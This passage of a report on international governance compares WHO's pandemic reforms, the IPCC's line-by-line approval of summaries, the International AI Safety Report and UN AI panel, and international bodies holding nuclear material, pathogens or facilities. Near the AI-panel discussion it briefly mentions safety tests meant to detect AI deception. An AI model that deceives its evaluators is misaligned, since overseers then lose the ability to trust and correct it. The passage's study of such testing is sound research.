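The advisory group reported in June 2025 that the available evidence favoured natural spread from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. WHO had asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information about the city's laboratories and their safety. China had not provided these, so the group could neither investigate nor rule out a laboratory accident. One member resigned shortly before publication, and three others asked to have their names taken off the report.

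The group's conclusion is sounder than the 2021 verdict because it separates the explanation the evidence favours from claims nobody has been able to check. Many of the earliest known patients had links to the market, and the raccoon dog DNA shows that susceptible animals were there. But the Independent Panel noted that the market may have amplified an outbreak that began elsewhere. In January 2025 the US Central Intelligence Agency judged, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely, but it has not published its evidence. WHO is unlikely to settle the matter without Chinese records, some of which may no longer exist.

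### The new rules

Governments amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect on 19 September 2025, according to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025). The United States had rejected them two months earlier, while it was leaving WHO. The director-general can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alarm for a disease that is spreading widely, or at high risk of doing so, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. If a government turns down WHO's offer of help and the danger is serious enough, WHO now "should", rather than "may", tell other countries what it knows. A new committee of governments will oversee how countries carry out the rules, but Phelan and Gostin describe it as non-punitive. They regret that the amendments do not cover sharing virus samples and genetic sequences,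 or clarify when travel restrictions are acceptable.

WHO's members adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Its central bargain is in an unfinished annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing". Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20% of the vaccines, drugs and tests they produce during a pandemic emergency, and would donate at least half of that share. The agreement gives WHO no power to order lockdowns, vaccinations or travel bans.

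Governments cannot sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex, as PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, explains. They missed their May 2026 deadline and extended it by a year. In September one of the agreement's architects warned about further delay (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). That month negotiators were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover, what laboratories and sequence databases would have to do, and whom an advisory group should report to. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network, reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush.

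After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, spoke of considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026)). The members again promised to finish in time for the World Health Assembly of May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026)). Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

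### What they would have changed in 2020

The new rules would have helped most with vaccines. A guaranteed share of production would have given WHO doses in early 2021, when COVAX was waiting behind richer buyers. That assumes enough manufacturers sign up and no government blocks the doses with an export ban like India's, which could still happen.

The higher alarm might have saved some time in February 2020, because governments would have had a formal declaration containing the word "pandemic" instead of waiting for Tedros to use it at a press conference on 11 March. But he would still have had to decide from the same limited evidence that the outbreak was an emergency, and the new declaration does not oblige governments to do anything specific. Countries that were reluctant to believe the first alarm might have ignored this one as well.

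The reforms would have done less about China's secrecy. China already had a legal duty in January 2020 to send WHO timely and detailed information. The annex would make the duty to share genomes more explicit, which might have helped Chinese scientists who wanted to publish, but the National Health Commission could still have forbidden it without penalty. The change from "may" to "should" would not have clearly applied either, because China answered WHO's questions with as little information as it could rather than openly refusing to cooperate.

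None of the reforms addresses WHO's errors over masks and airborne spread. Avoiding them would have required WHO to consult a wider range of scientists and be franker about its uncertainty. The reforms also would not have given investigators access to the laboratories in Wuhan.

The Independent Panel had proposed that WHO's experts get short-notice access to outbreak sites in every country, with standing visas so that no government could delay them. It also wanted WHO to have explicit authority to publish information about dangerous outbreaks without a government's approval. Amanda Glassman of the Center for Global Development, a research institute, doubted at the time that a right to investigate without a country's approval was realistic, according to PBS. Governments then spent several years negotiating two sets of rules and included no such right in either.

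## The climate panel's government-approved summaries and the new scientific panels on AI

The IPCC draws on a much wider group of experts than WHO did when assessing the airborne spread of COVID-19, and it gives governments a formal say in the wording of its main findings. Because it only advises, it is the closest precedent for the scientific panels on AI that governments have set up since 2023.

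### How scientists and governments share the writing

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988 to assess published research on climate change. Its three working groups cover the physical science, the effects of climate change, and ways of limiting it (mitigation). Each group usually publishes one report of more than a thousand pages per assessment cycle. The sixth cycle ran from 2015 to 2023.

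Governments nominate most of the authors, and a bureau of climate experts elected by governments selects from the nominees. For the sixth assessment, the bureau picked 721 people from 2,858 nominations (Crippa and Bayer 2026, *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*). A government can therefore influence the pool of candidates but cannot be sure of placing a particular scientist. Governments also elect the panel's chair, and in 2002 they replaced Robert Watson after American lobbying.

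Under the procedures in IPCC (2013), governments "accept" the full report as a whole, and its chapters remain the authors' responsibility. Governments "approve" the Summary for Policymakers line by line, in a meeting that lasts about a week, with authors present. Approval needs consensus, so a few determined delegations can hold up a sentence. The authors check that every change is consistent with the full report. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which draws lessons from the IPCC for AI, describes this check as a veto.

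The authors' veto protects the summary well against false additions but much less against deletions, because a summary can omit a finding without contradicting the full report.

### What governments deleted in Berlin

In April 2014, delegates from 107 countries met in Berlin to approve the summary on mitigation. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) records the argument in detail. The draft contained figures that sorted countries into the World Bank's four income groups and showed each group's emissions. The authors said income determined emissions more than any other indicator they had assessed.

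Several developing countries objected that grouping countries by income left out history, and that using their income at a single date biased the results. They were also thinking about the next climate treaty. The existing treaty placed most obligations on a fixed list of developed countries, which might use a chart of emissions by income to argue that fast-growing economies such as China should do more.

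A smaller group met over three days without agreeing. The authors offered to keep roughly the same four groups and drop the word "income" everywhere except in a footnote, but some countries rejected that too. On Friday evening Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the working group's co-chairs, proposed deleting the figures. The delegates also cut two paragraphs and part of a third on how emissions differed between regions and income groups, along with two references to the chapters that contained the missing material.

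The full report kept the income groups. According to the Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*, deletions from a summary do not affect the chapters or the longer technical summary. Minutes published by the IPCC show that thirteen delegations, including India and Saudi Arabia, recorded reservations about the groupings. Researchers could still find the figures, but a minister who read only the summary would not know they existed.

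The deletions helped more than one side. One of the deleted figures counted emissions in two ways, by the country that burned the fuel and by the country that consumed the resulting goods. The second method usually raises the share of rich countries, which import many goods from poorer ones.

Delegates also cut the section on international cooperation from 677 words to 233. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the underlying chapter, criticised the process in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014). He later wrote in Resources' *Understanding the IPCC* that governments had removed passages because they conflicted with negotiating positions, and had not disputed the science in them.

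Other contested findings also stayed in the summary that week. Several developing countries wanted to remove the statement that scenarios likely to keep warming below 2°C involve cutting global emissions by 40 to 70% by 2050, but it stayed. Saudi Arabia and others objected to a sentence attributing 80% of the growth in emissions between 2000 and 2010 to burning fossil fuels. The panel's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, warned that suppressing facts would be a "dereliction of the IPCC's responsibility". The final text was longer but no weaker, giving 78% for the period since 1970 and a similar share for 2000 to 2010.

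### Whether approval dilutes the findings

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared the drafts and final versions of eight summaries from the fourth and fifth assessments. All eight grew longer, by 17 to 53%. The Berlin summary grew 27% longer even though it lost three whole figures and ten panels in all.

They also classified 886 changes to the 2014 summary on the effects of climate change. The summary's authors made 598 of these before the approval meeting, in response to written comments, mostly to improve clarity, scientific rigour or explanation. The other 288, made at the meeting, focused more on policy relevance and emphasis. This is good evidence that governments rarely strip a summary of its substance, but weaker evidence about whether they make it vaguer, because a text can become both longer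 and vaguer. Christopher Field, who co-wrote the paper, had also co-chaired the group that wrote the summary, so he was partly judging his own work.

Governments use the process to protect their interests. Bayer and Crippa (2025), in *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations*, examined 4,954 written comments on the 43-page draft of the 2022 mitigation summary, or about 115 a page. Oil-producing countries commented more than others, and governments concentrated their comments on passages that affected important industries at home.

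IPCC authors acted on about 31% of the comments that Crippa and Bayer analysed in their 2026 paper. Authors were more likely to accept comments from the government of the country where they worked. The United States and Germany each had 37% of their comments accepted, and Australia 43%. Direct pressure does not seem to explain this favouritism, because authors employed by governments did not show it. Crippa and Bayer suggest that academics benefit when reports steer their country's research money towards their own fields. That explanation is tentative, since their experiment on IPCC authors found no favouritism.

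But accepting a comment does not necessarily weaken a finding. For example, the authors added an explanation in response to an American question about why solar and onshore wind had similar capacity but different shares of electricity production. The more worrying result is that countries with many scientists on the panel have an advantage, on top of the money and staff that help them to comment.

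### Whether the panel is too cautious

In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" because they fear seeming alarmist. Sea level is their best example. The IPCC's 2007 report projected a rise of 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s, but that range left out any future speed-up in ice-sheet flow, which scientists could not yet model well. The IPCC's 2013 report included an estimate of the speed-up and projected a rise of as much as 98 cm by 2100.

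The panel has also made errors of overstatement, so its record does not support a general charge of understatement. Its first report, in 1990, projected warming of about 0.3°C a decade if emissions continued to grow unchecked, and the world warmed more slowly than that. A chapter of the 2007 assessment wrongly said that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, which led to an outside review of the IPCC's procedures in 2010.

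The charge is stronger for unlikely but extreme outcomes. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* warns that a focus on consensus may exclude or play down such possibilities, which policymakers also need to understand. In Berlin, delegates deleted, at China's suggestion, a statement that temperatures above the summary's range "cannot be excluded". Much of the concern about AI is about catastrophes that experts consider uncertain, so a similar deletion from an AI panel's summary could remove the main reason for having the panel.

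### What governments commit to when they approve

The best argument for line-by-line approval is that it makes the science harder for governments to disown. *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025) says that approval creates an official view of climate change, which delegates usually do not challenge in UN climate talks.

The carbon budget shows how this can work. The idea is that warming depends mainly on the total carbon dioxide people have ever emitted, so any temperature limit implies a maximum total. At the 2013 approval session, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed references to it, according to *Changing climate change*, a study of how the idea entered the panel's reports. The scientists who wrote the panel's chapter had expected resistance because of earlier comments and had prepared the chapter to withstand it. The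 budget was reportedly the last item the governments approved, and it has since become a standard part of climate policy.

But supporters of government approval sometimes overstate how much it commits governments to. In December 2018 the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait stopped UN climate talks from "welcoming" an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming, two months after governments had approved its summary. Approval also has little effect on politicians who took no part in it. The 2025 study *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions* found that British legislators had missed one of the IPCC's key messages.

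### The dispute over the seventh assessment

The panel's influence has given governments more reason to fight over it. Hannah Hughes, who has studied the IPCC for 15 years, argued in an article for Aberystwyth University (2024) that the better the panel spreads climate knowledge, the more it gets drawn into climate politics.

The main dispute is about when to finish the panel's seventh assessment. Countries review their progress under the Paris Agreement every five years, and the next review ends in 2028. At a meeting in Hangzhou, China, in February 2025, governments failed for the third time to agree on a timetable for the assessment, although the session overran by about 30 hours, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025). The research institute Climate Analytics (2025) reported that India, Saudi Arabia and China opposed a schedule that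 would deliver the reports in time for the review, and said that missing the review would be a major victory for fossil fuel interests.

Opponents of the faster schedule said it would leave scientists in poorer countries too little time to contribute. They had a point, since five countries supplied almost 40% of the last mitigation report's authors. But a delay would also let governments avoid an up-to-date assessment when they have to account for their progress. Buck and colleagues expected the cycle to end in 2029 or 2030. The United States announced in January 2026 that it was leaving the panel.

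### Two panels on AI

Governments meeting at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind modern AI. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

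| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 721 in the sixth assessment | More than 100 experts | 40 members |
| Appointment | Governments nominate, an elected bureau selects | Britain chose the chair, who leads the experts | The Secretary-General proposes, the General Assembly appoints |
| Governments' control of the text | Approve the summary line by line | Nominate advisers, but the experts decide | No line-by-line approval |
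| Main reports | Every five to seven years or so | Yearly, with shorter updates | Yearly |

The second International AI Safety Report, published on 3 February 2026, has 220 pages and 1,451 references (BISI, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Its experts found that AI was improving faster than many specialists had expected, and that methods of managing its risks were getting better but were still insufficient. The UN, the EU, the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) and 29 countries each nominated an adviser, but the experts had full discretion over the content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

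The UN panel published its first findings in July in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026). Its members serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government or company, according to the United Nations. The panel warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities (IISD, 2026). It presented the report to governments in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and its next report will inform a second meeting in New York in May 2027 (Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded).

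Bengio helps to lead both panels, so they are not fully independent of each other. When they reach the same conclusion, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had separate leaders. A government that distrusts Bengio also has a reason to dismiss both.

The United States did not support either effort in 2026, although China supported both. The American government had backed the first International AI Safety Report in 2025 but declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the UN panel's members by 117 votes to two, with China in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

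Neither AI panel needs governments to approve its text, so the American refusals did not change either report. Under the IPCC's consensus rule, the United States could have insisted on deletions. It would then have found the report harder to disown, though the 2018 dispute over the 1.5°C report suggests it might have disowned it anyway. Governments have less influence over the AI panels' findings, but the country with the leading AI companies has not agreed to any of them.

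Independence from governments also does not give the AI panels access to companies. Both panels work mainly from existing research, and neither can compel a developer to hand over test results or open its models to outside scientists. The IPCC has no such powers either, but it needs them less because anyone with suitable instruments can measure the atmosphere. A few companies own the most capable AI models and decide what outsiders can learn about them. A developer can therefore keep an alarming test result out of both panels' reports by not disclosing it.

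### Annual reports and models that change within months

The IPCC's long cycle suits a subject whose basic findings change slowly. Michael Oppenheimer, a Princeton scientist who has contributed to several IPCC assessments, estimates that only about 5 to 10% of the science in each new assessment is new, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. He would prefer fewer assessments and more short reports on particular questions.

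A cycle of that length would be useless for describing what current AI systems can do. A panel that took six years and reported in 2026 would have started in 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT. According to the February report, AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier (quoted in barnoldlaw, 2026, *AI Safety*). That is at least a threefold increase in a year, and at the same pace the length of task would grow more than 700-fold over six years.

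Even an annual report has trouble keeping up with AI progress. By December 2026 AI agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the half-hour figure was badly out of date within ten months. Bengio's team had anticipated this problem and published two interim updates in late 2025, according to Dear Hueman's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Such updates are practical partly because no government has to approve them.

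The IPCC's rules give governments at least eight weeks to comment in writing on a summary, and the approval meeting takes about another week. Most of the IPCC's years-long cycle is spent assembling authors, reading tens of thousands of papers and revising drafts. An AI panel could therefore add government approval to an annual report by delaying it a few months, if governments agreed. The timetable dispute and the Berlin session suggest that they often would not, especially on findings that affected their own companies.

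Government approval would make more sense for findings that outlast a particular model, such as whether a type of safety test can detect deception. Governments could negotiate a short statement of these findings every few years, while scientists published frequent reports on capabilities without their approval.

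## Bodies that hold dangerous materials or run facilities themselves

The climate and AI panels only advise, and inspectors check material that others hold. A few international bodies have acquired nuclear material, pathogens or large machines of their own. They may have less control than this suggests, because an agency can own something without holding it. Legal ownership is the right to decide what happens to a thing, physical custody means keeping it on one's own secured site, and operation means running the plant or laboratory from day to day.

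| Arrangement | Legal owner | Physical custody | Day-to-day operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946, never adopted) | International authority | International authority | International authority |
| IAEA uranium bank | IAEA | Plant in Kazakhstan | The same plant |
| Last smallpox virus stocks | No treaty settles it | American and Russian government laboratories | The same laboratories, with WHO approving research |
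| WHO BioHub | Depends on the agreement with the sender | Swiss government laboratory | The same laboratory |
| Euratom's fissile material | Euratom | Companies and governments | Companies and governments |
| Urenco enrichment plants | Two governments and two German energy companies | Urenco | Urenco |
| Eurodif enrichment plant | Shareholders from several countries | French operator | French operator |
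| CERN's accelerators | CERN | CERN | CERN |
| ITER fusion reactor | ITER Organization | ITER Organization | ITER Organization |

### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, led a committee on how to bring the technology under international control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that the committee's consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, started from the premise that inspection would not be enough. They proposed a UN authority that would own the world's uranium mines, run every plant that could make bomb material and do its own weapons research. The authority would spread its plants across many countries, so that no country would have a large advantage if the system collapsed.

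Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Harry Truman's delegate, presented a revised plan to the UN on 14 June. It kept the consultants' best argument, that ownership makes inspection easier. If only the authority may run dangerous plants, anyone else's plant is "an unambiguous danger signal", as Baruch put it in the speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). The IAEA has never had this advantage, because the NPT lets its members enrich uranium. IAEA inspectors in Iran had to work out what a plant was for, whereas under Baruch's rule its existence would have been enough to show a violation.

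Baruch also made the plan tougher by demanding swift punishment for violators, with no Security Council veto to protect them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed disarming first. Governments would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect, each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. In December the UN's atomic energy commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

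The Soviet Union had good reasons to think the order of steps in Baruch's plan was unfair. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, pointed out that its only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium deposits. The plan asked it to give up the second at the start, by submitting to a survey of its uranium, while the United States still had its bombs. The Soviet Union also believed that the United States had an unfair advantage in the Security Council, according to a historian quoted by Summerscales (2026) in *The Race to Nonproliferation*.

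The veto mattered less than Baruch thought. Wallace and Acheson both argued that if a country seized the authority's plants, the others could go to war without asking the Security Council.

A fairer plan would probably have failed too. Joseph Stalin had launched a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, and he did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Gromyko's view forty years later was that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and knew that Truman would not either, according to the historian David Holloway in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Zaidi and Dafoe write that by mid-1946 the American government had also lost hope and was negotiating mainly for propaganda.

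According to Hatz's review, many researchers on AI governance treat the episode as a warning, and one work it covers concludes that rivals will never see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. That is a reasonable lesson to draw from the order of steps. But governments never set up the authority, so its failure is no evidence about whether such a body could have kept its plants safe. Baruch himself expected that a country that seized a plant could make a bomb within 12 months, so international ownership would have done little more than give other countries time to react.

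When governments did create an atomic agency in 1957, they gave it a much smaller role. By then prospectors had found far more uranium than anyone expected in 1946, and Summerscales says this had made controlling the mines unworkable.

### The uranium bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA does own one large stock of nuclear material, a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. The reserve is meant to reassure countries that they can get reactor fuel without building their own enrichment plants.

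The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, offered the first $50 million in 2006, with money from the investor Warren Buffett, on condition that governments contribute another $100 million. The United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Norway and Kazakhstan contributed it. The IAEA's Board approved the bank in 2010, and the first uranium arrived in October 2019. NucNet reported that the $150 million should cover about 20 years of operation, so the bank does not need money from governments each year.

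Kazakhstan hosts and operates the bank, and its authorities are responsible for safety and security there. The IAEA decides who may buy the uranium. According to the IAEA, a buyer must have lost its normal supply because of exceptional circumstances and have no other way to get fuel. It must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement and no safeguards problem before the Board, which rules out Iran. AsiaNews (2015) reports that buyers may not enrich the uranium further or pass it on without the agency's consent.

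The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports that no country had asked for any of the fuel, according to the Ulba plant. The bank is a form of insurance, so the lack of requests doesn't mean it has failed, but nobody knows how well it would work in a crisis. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so shipments would normally have to cross Russia or China, and Russia enriched part of the stock. No country has clearly given up enrichment because the bank exists. The United Arab Emirates renounced enrichment in 2009, before the IAEA's Board had approved the bank.

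The stock is safe to leave in an ordinary industrial plant because nobody can make a bomb from it without enriching it further, and Kazakhstan has no enrichment plant. The stock would be much more dangerous in a country that had one. If the uranium is enriched to nearly 5%, the bank holds about three tonnes of uranium-235, which further enrichment could turn into roughly 100 significant quantities.

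Governments have looked to other countries, rather than the IAEA, to take material closer to weapons grade. In 1994 the United States flew about 600 kg of Soviet-era highly enriched uranium to Tennessee from the same Ulba plant in Kazakhstan. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia. In 2026 Kazakhstan offered to take Iran's current stock as part of a peace deal, according to Chapple's *Project Sapphire*. The IAEA's Statute would let it hold such material itself, but it would need guards and depots that it has never had.

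### The last smallpox virus

Smallpox killed up to 30% of the people who caught it. WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980 and persuaded laboratories around the world to destroy their samples or send them to one of two places. The remaining official stocks are at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and at Vector, a Russian state laboratory near Novosibirsk. WHO does not hold the virus itself. A committee it set up in 1999 oversees all research using live virus, and WHO arranges safety inspections of both sites (WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*).

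WHO's members decided in 1996 that the two laboratories should destroy their smallpox stocks in June 1999. Shortly before the deadline they postponed destruction until 2002 at the latest, and in 2002 they extended the delay so that research could continue. They discussed it again in 2007, 2011, 2014, 2016 and 2019 without setting a new date. PHM, a health campaign group, has repeatedly called for destruction and was still doing so before the 2024 assembly.

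Supporters of keeping the smallpox virus say scientists need it to test drugs and vaccines in case the disease returns. They can point to tecovirimat, an antiviral that American regulators approved in 2018 after research that included tests on the live virus. Opponents reply that the research is itself risky. Global Health Watch's *Smallpox eradication* recounts that many governments objected in 2005 to American plans to genetically modify the virus.

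Advances in genetics have weakened both the case for destroying the smallpox stocks and the case for keeping them. Scientists can now build a virus from its published genetic sequence, as a Canadian team showed in 2017 by making horsepox, a close relative of smallpox. WHO accepts that someone could create the smallpox virus in a similar way. Destroying the stocks would therefore not guarantee that the virus was gone, and there is less need to keep them because scientists could recreate the virus if they needed it.

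WHO cannot force the United States or Russia to destroy their smallpox stocks, and both governments have wanted to keep them. Each also has some reason to distrust the other. According to Ken Alibek, a senior Soviet weapons scientist who defected, the Vector laboratory in Russia worked on smallpox as a weapon in the late 1980s, before it became an official repository.

In July 2014 workers clearing a cold-storage room on the campus of the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, found six vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s. Tests showed that the virus in at least two of the vials was still alive, and the CDC destroyed all six the following February. WHO's inspectors could not have found them, because they visit only the two official repositories. IAEA inspectors had similarly narrow access in Iraq, which deliberately hid material from them, whereas the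 US government had forgotten it had the vials.

In September 2019 a gas cylinder exploded during repairs at Vector, starting a fire and burning a worker. Russian officials said there were no dangerous pathogens in the room, and there is no evidence that any escaped. WHO keeps no staff at either repository, so in the first hours other governments had to rely on Russia's account.

The smallpox virus is the most dangerous material that WHO has a formal role in overseeing. Two laboratories hold it, and the arrangement has lasted more than forty years without a known escape from either. That is an achievement, but the laboratories deserve most of the credit for keeping the virus secure. WHO has given other governments some information about what happens there, but it has been unable to carry out its members' decision to end the arrangement.

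### WHO's pathogen laboratory in Switzerland

In May 2021 WHO and Switzerland agreed to set up a store for new pathogens at the Spiez laboratory, which Russian intelligence officers had planned to visit in 2018. Countries can send samples to this "BioHub", and other laboratories can obtain them through WHO for research. The Swiss defence ministry's civil protection office runs the laboratory, so WHO again relies on a host country to keep the samples and run the facility.

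Sending samples to the BioHub is voluntary, according to Spiez Laboratory's *Labor Spiez as Repository for the WHO BioHub Network*. Health Policy Watch reported that Luxembourg sent the first samples of the COVID-19 virus in February 2022, and that South Africa and Britain also contributed during the trial phase. By then dozens of laboratories already had the virus. The BioHub would be far more useful in the first week of an outbreak, when one government may have the only samples, but that government could still decline to send them. In February 2026, WHO showed governments a plan for a wider laboratory network as part of the negotiations on sharing pathogens, according to Patnaik (2026).

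### Euratom, Urenco and Eurodif

Six European countries founded the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) in 1957. On paper, it came closer to Baruch's idea than any other body. Its treaty makes the enriched uranium and plutonium in its members' civilian industries the property of the Community, but exempts material for defence. The next article gives whoever lawfully possesses the material an "unlimited right of use and consumption", so power companies buy, burn and sell their fuel much as they would if they owned it. When Britain left Euratom, the withdrawal agreement ended the Community's ownership of the material there at the end of 2020, and the material did not have to move.

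Euratom has more practical power over companies through its inspectors, who work for the European Commission. In 1990 the Commission put a German fuel manufacturer under outside administrators for four months after the company mistakenly sent enriched uranium to the United States. This is a rare case of an international body taking partial control of a nuclear business. It worked because European law applied directly to the company and the German government accepted it.

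Urenco is a commercial company that enriches uranium. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany created it under a 1970 treaty, partly so that none of them would have its own centrifuge programme. The British and Dutch governments each own a third, two German energy companies share the rest, and a committee of the three governments must approve sensitive decisions. Urenco has supplied enriched uranium for reactors for half a century, and none of the three countries has used it to make a bomb.

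In the 1970s, however, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, copied its centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan. Pakistan used them to build its bomb, and Khan's smuggling network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Joint ownership let the three governments check one another, but it did not stop an employee with access to the drawings from copying them, and the governments could not recover the designs afterward.

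France founded Eurodif in 1973 with partners including Italy, Spain and Belgium to build an enrichment plant in southern France. The partners put in money and were entitled to shares of the output, while France kept the technology and ran the plant. The shah's government in Iran bought an indirect stake of about 10% and lent $1 billion for construction.

After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled its uranium contract and asked for its money back. It later wanted the uranium, but France said the contract had lapsed. The two countries settled in 1991, with France repaying the loan and interest. Iran kept its shares but never received any uranium. When Iran cited unreliable suppliers to justify Natanz, it left out its own decision to withdraw. But the dispute also shows how little a shareholder can do when the plant is in another country, since France could refuse to deliver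 and Iran could only sue or negotiate.

### CERN and ITER

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, owns, houses and runs its equipment. European governments founded it in 1954 and pay for it according to the size of their economies. Its convention says it "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and requires it to make its results public. Those terms remove most of the reasons for governments to fight over it, because no member loses a military advantage by sharing the accelerators and non-members can still read the results.

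Russia was never a member of CERN but had cooperated with it since Soviet times. About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked there before the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to Physics Today. In December 2023 CERN's council decided to let the cooperation agreement expire (CERN, 2023). When it did, on 30 November 2024, roughly 500 scientists lost access (Chemistry World, 2024). Russia's foreign ministry called the decision "politically motivated and absolutely unacceptable" (World Nuclear News, *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow*, 2024).

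The break was incomplete because CERN kept a separate agreement with an international institute at Dubna, near Moscow. The laboratory lost skilled people and money, but its accelerators kept running. No part of the main machine was on Russian territory, where Russia could have shut it down or kept it.

ITER, in southern France, is an experimental reactor for nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States founded it by treaty in 2006. Russia is still a full partner in ITER, unlike in CERN.

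| Milestone | Plan of 2016 | Plan of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025 | 2034 |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel for fusion power | 2035 | 2039 |

The nine-year slip in the first row exaggerates the delay. According to ITER (2024), the 2025 date was for a brief test of little scientific value, whereas the new plan starts with a more complete machine and 27 months of research. The four-year slip in the last row better measures the change since 2016. But ITER was already late in 2016, the year its managers had once planned to run the first test.

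ITER's estimated cost rose from about €5 billion at the start to around €15 billion by 2010, according to Physics World. The 2024 plan added another €5 billion. The total is uncertain because members contribute mostly by building components at home, and each counts its costs differently. In 2018 the US Department of Energy put the full cost at $65 billion, about three times ITER's own figure.

Each member wanted contracts for its own companies and a share of the expertise. Meeting these demands kept all seven in the project, but it also meant that parts from different continents had to fit together and that managers could not simply replace a slow supplier. In 2014 an independent review described the project as being in "a malaise". In *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development* (2025), the project's current head, Pietro Barabaschi, claims that it has performed much better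 since the recent reforms. Nuclear Engineering International reported that work was still following the 2024 plan in mid-2026, when engineers installed the last section of the central magnet.

A delay like this is tolerable in a research project that threatens nobody. It would matter much more for a body that had to stay ahead of private companies, as Baruch wanted his proposed atomic authority to stay ahead of every government in research.

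### What governments have been willing to share

The arrangements that worked well had advantages besides good management. The uranium bank holds material that has little military use where it is stored, and CERN publishes its results. Both had willing hosts, since Kazakhstan wanted credit for its record on disarmament and Switzerland and France gained a leading laboratory. Both also had dependable money, the bank from an endowment and CERN from regular dues. ITER had a willing host and open science too, but the way its members paid for it contributed to its delays.

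Governments keep more control when the hazard is greater. They left the smallpox virus in national laboratories and sent the most dangerous uranium to the United States or Russia. Urenco is the main exception, because its three founding governments shared centrifuge technology that can make bomb material, but they were close allies under American protection. Proposals for a "CERN for AI" often describe a body that might have to keep its results secret, which CERN has no experience of doing.

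No international body has held a decisive military capability, meaning one that could determine the outcome of a major war. The UN Charter provides for members to make armed forces available to the Security Council, but members never concluded the agreements this required. In the 1960s the United States proposed a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and multinational crews, then dropped the idea when its allies could not agree. NATO owns a small fleet of radar aircraft, which multinational crews fly from Germany. These aircraft are useful in a war but carry no weapons. The nuclear bombs that the United States keeps in Europe for NATO remain in American custody.

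Governments decided in advance what to hand over, and they chose things they could do without. No government has let an agency hold a decisive weapon, so the good record of the uranium bank and CERN is weak evidence about whether an agency could keep one safe.

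## Who pays, who appoints and who can leave

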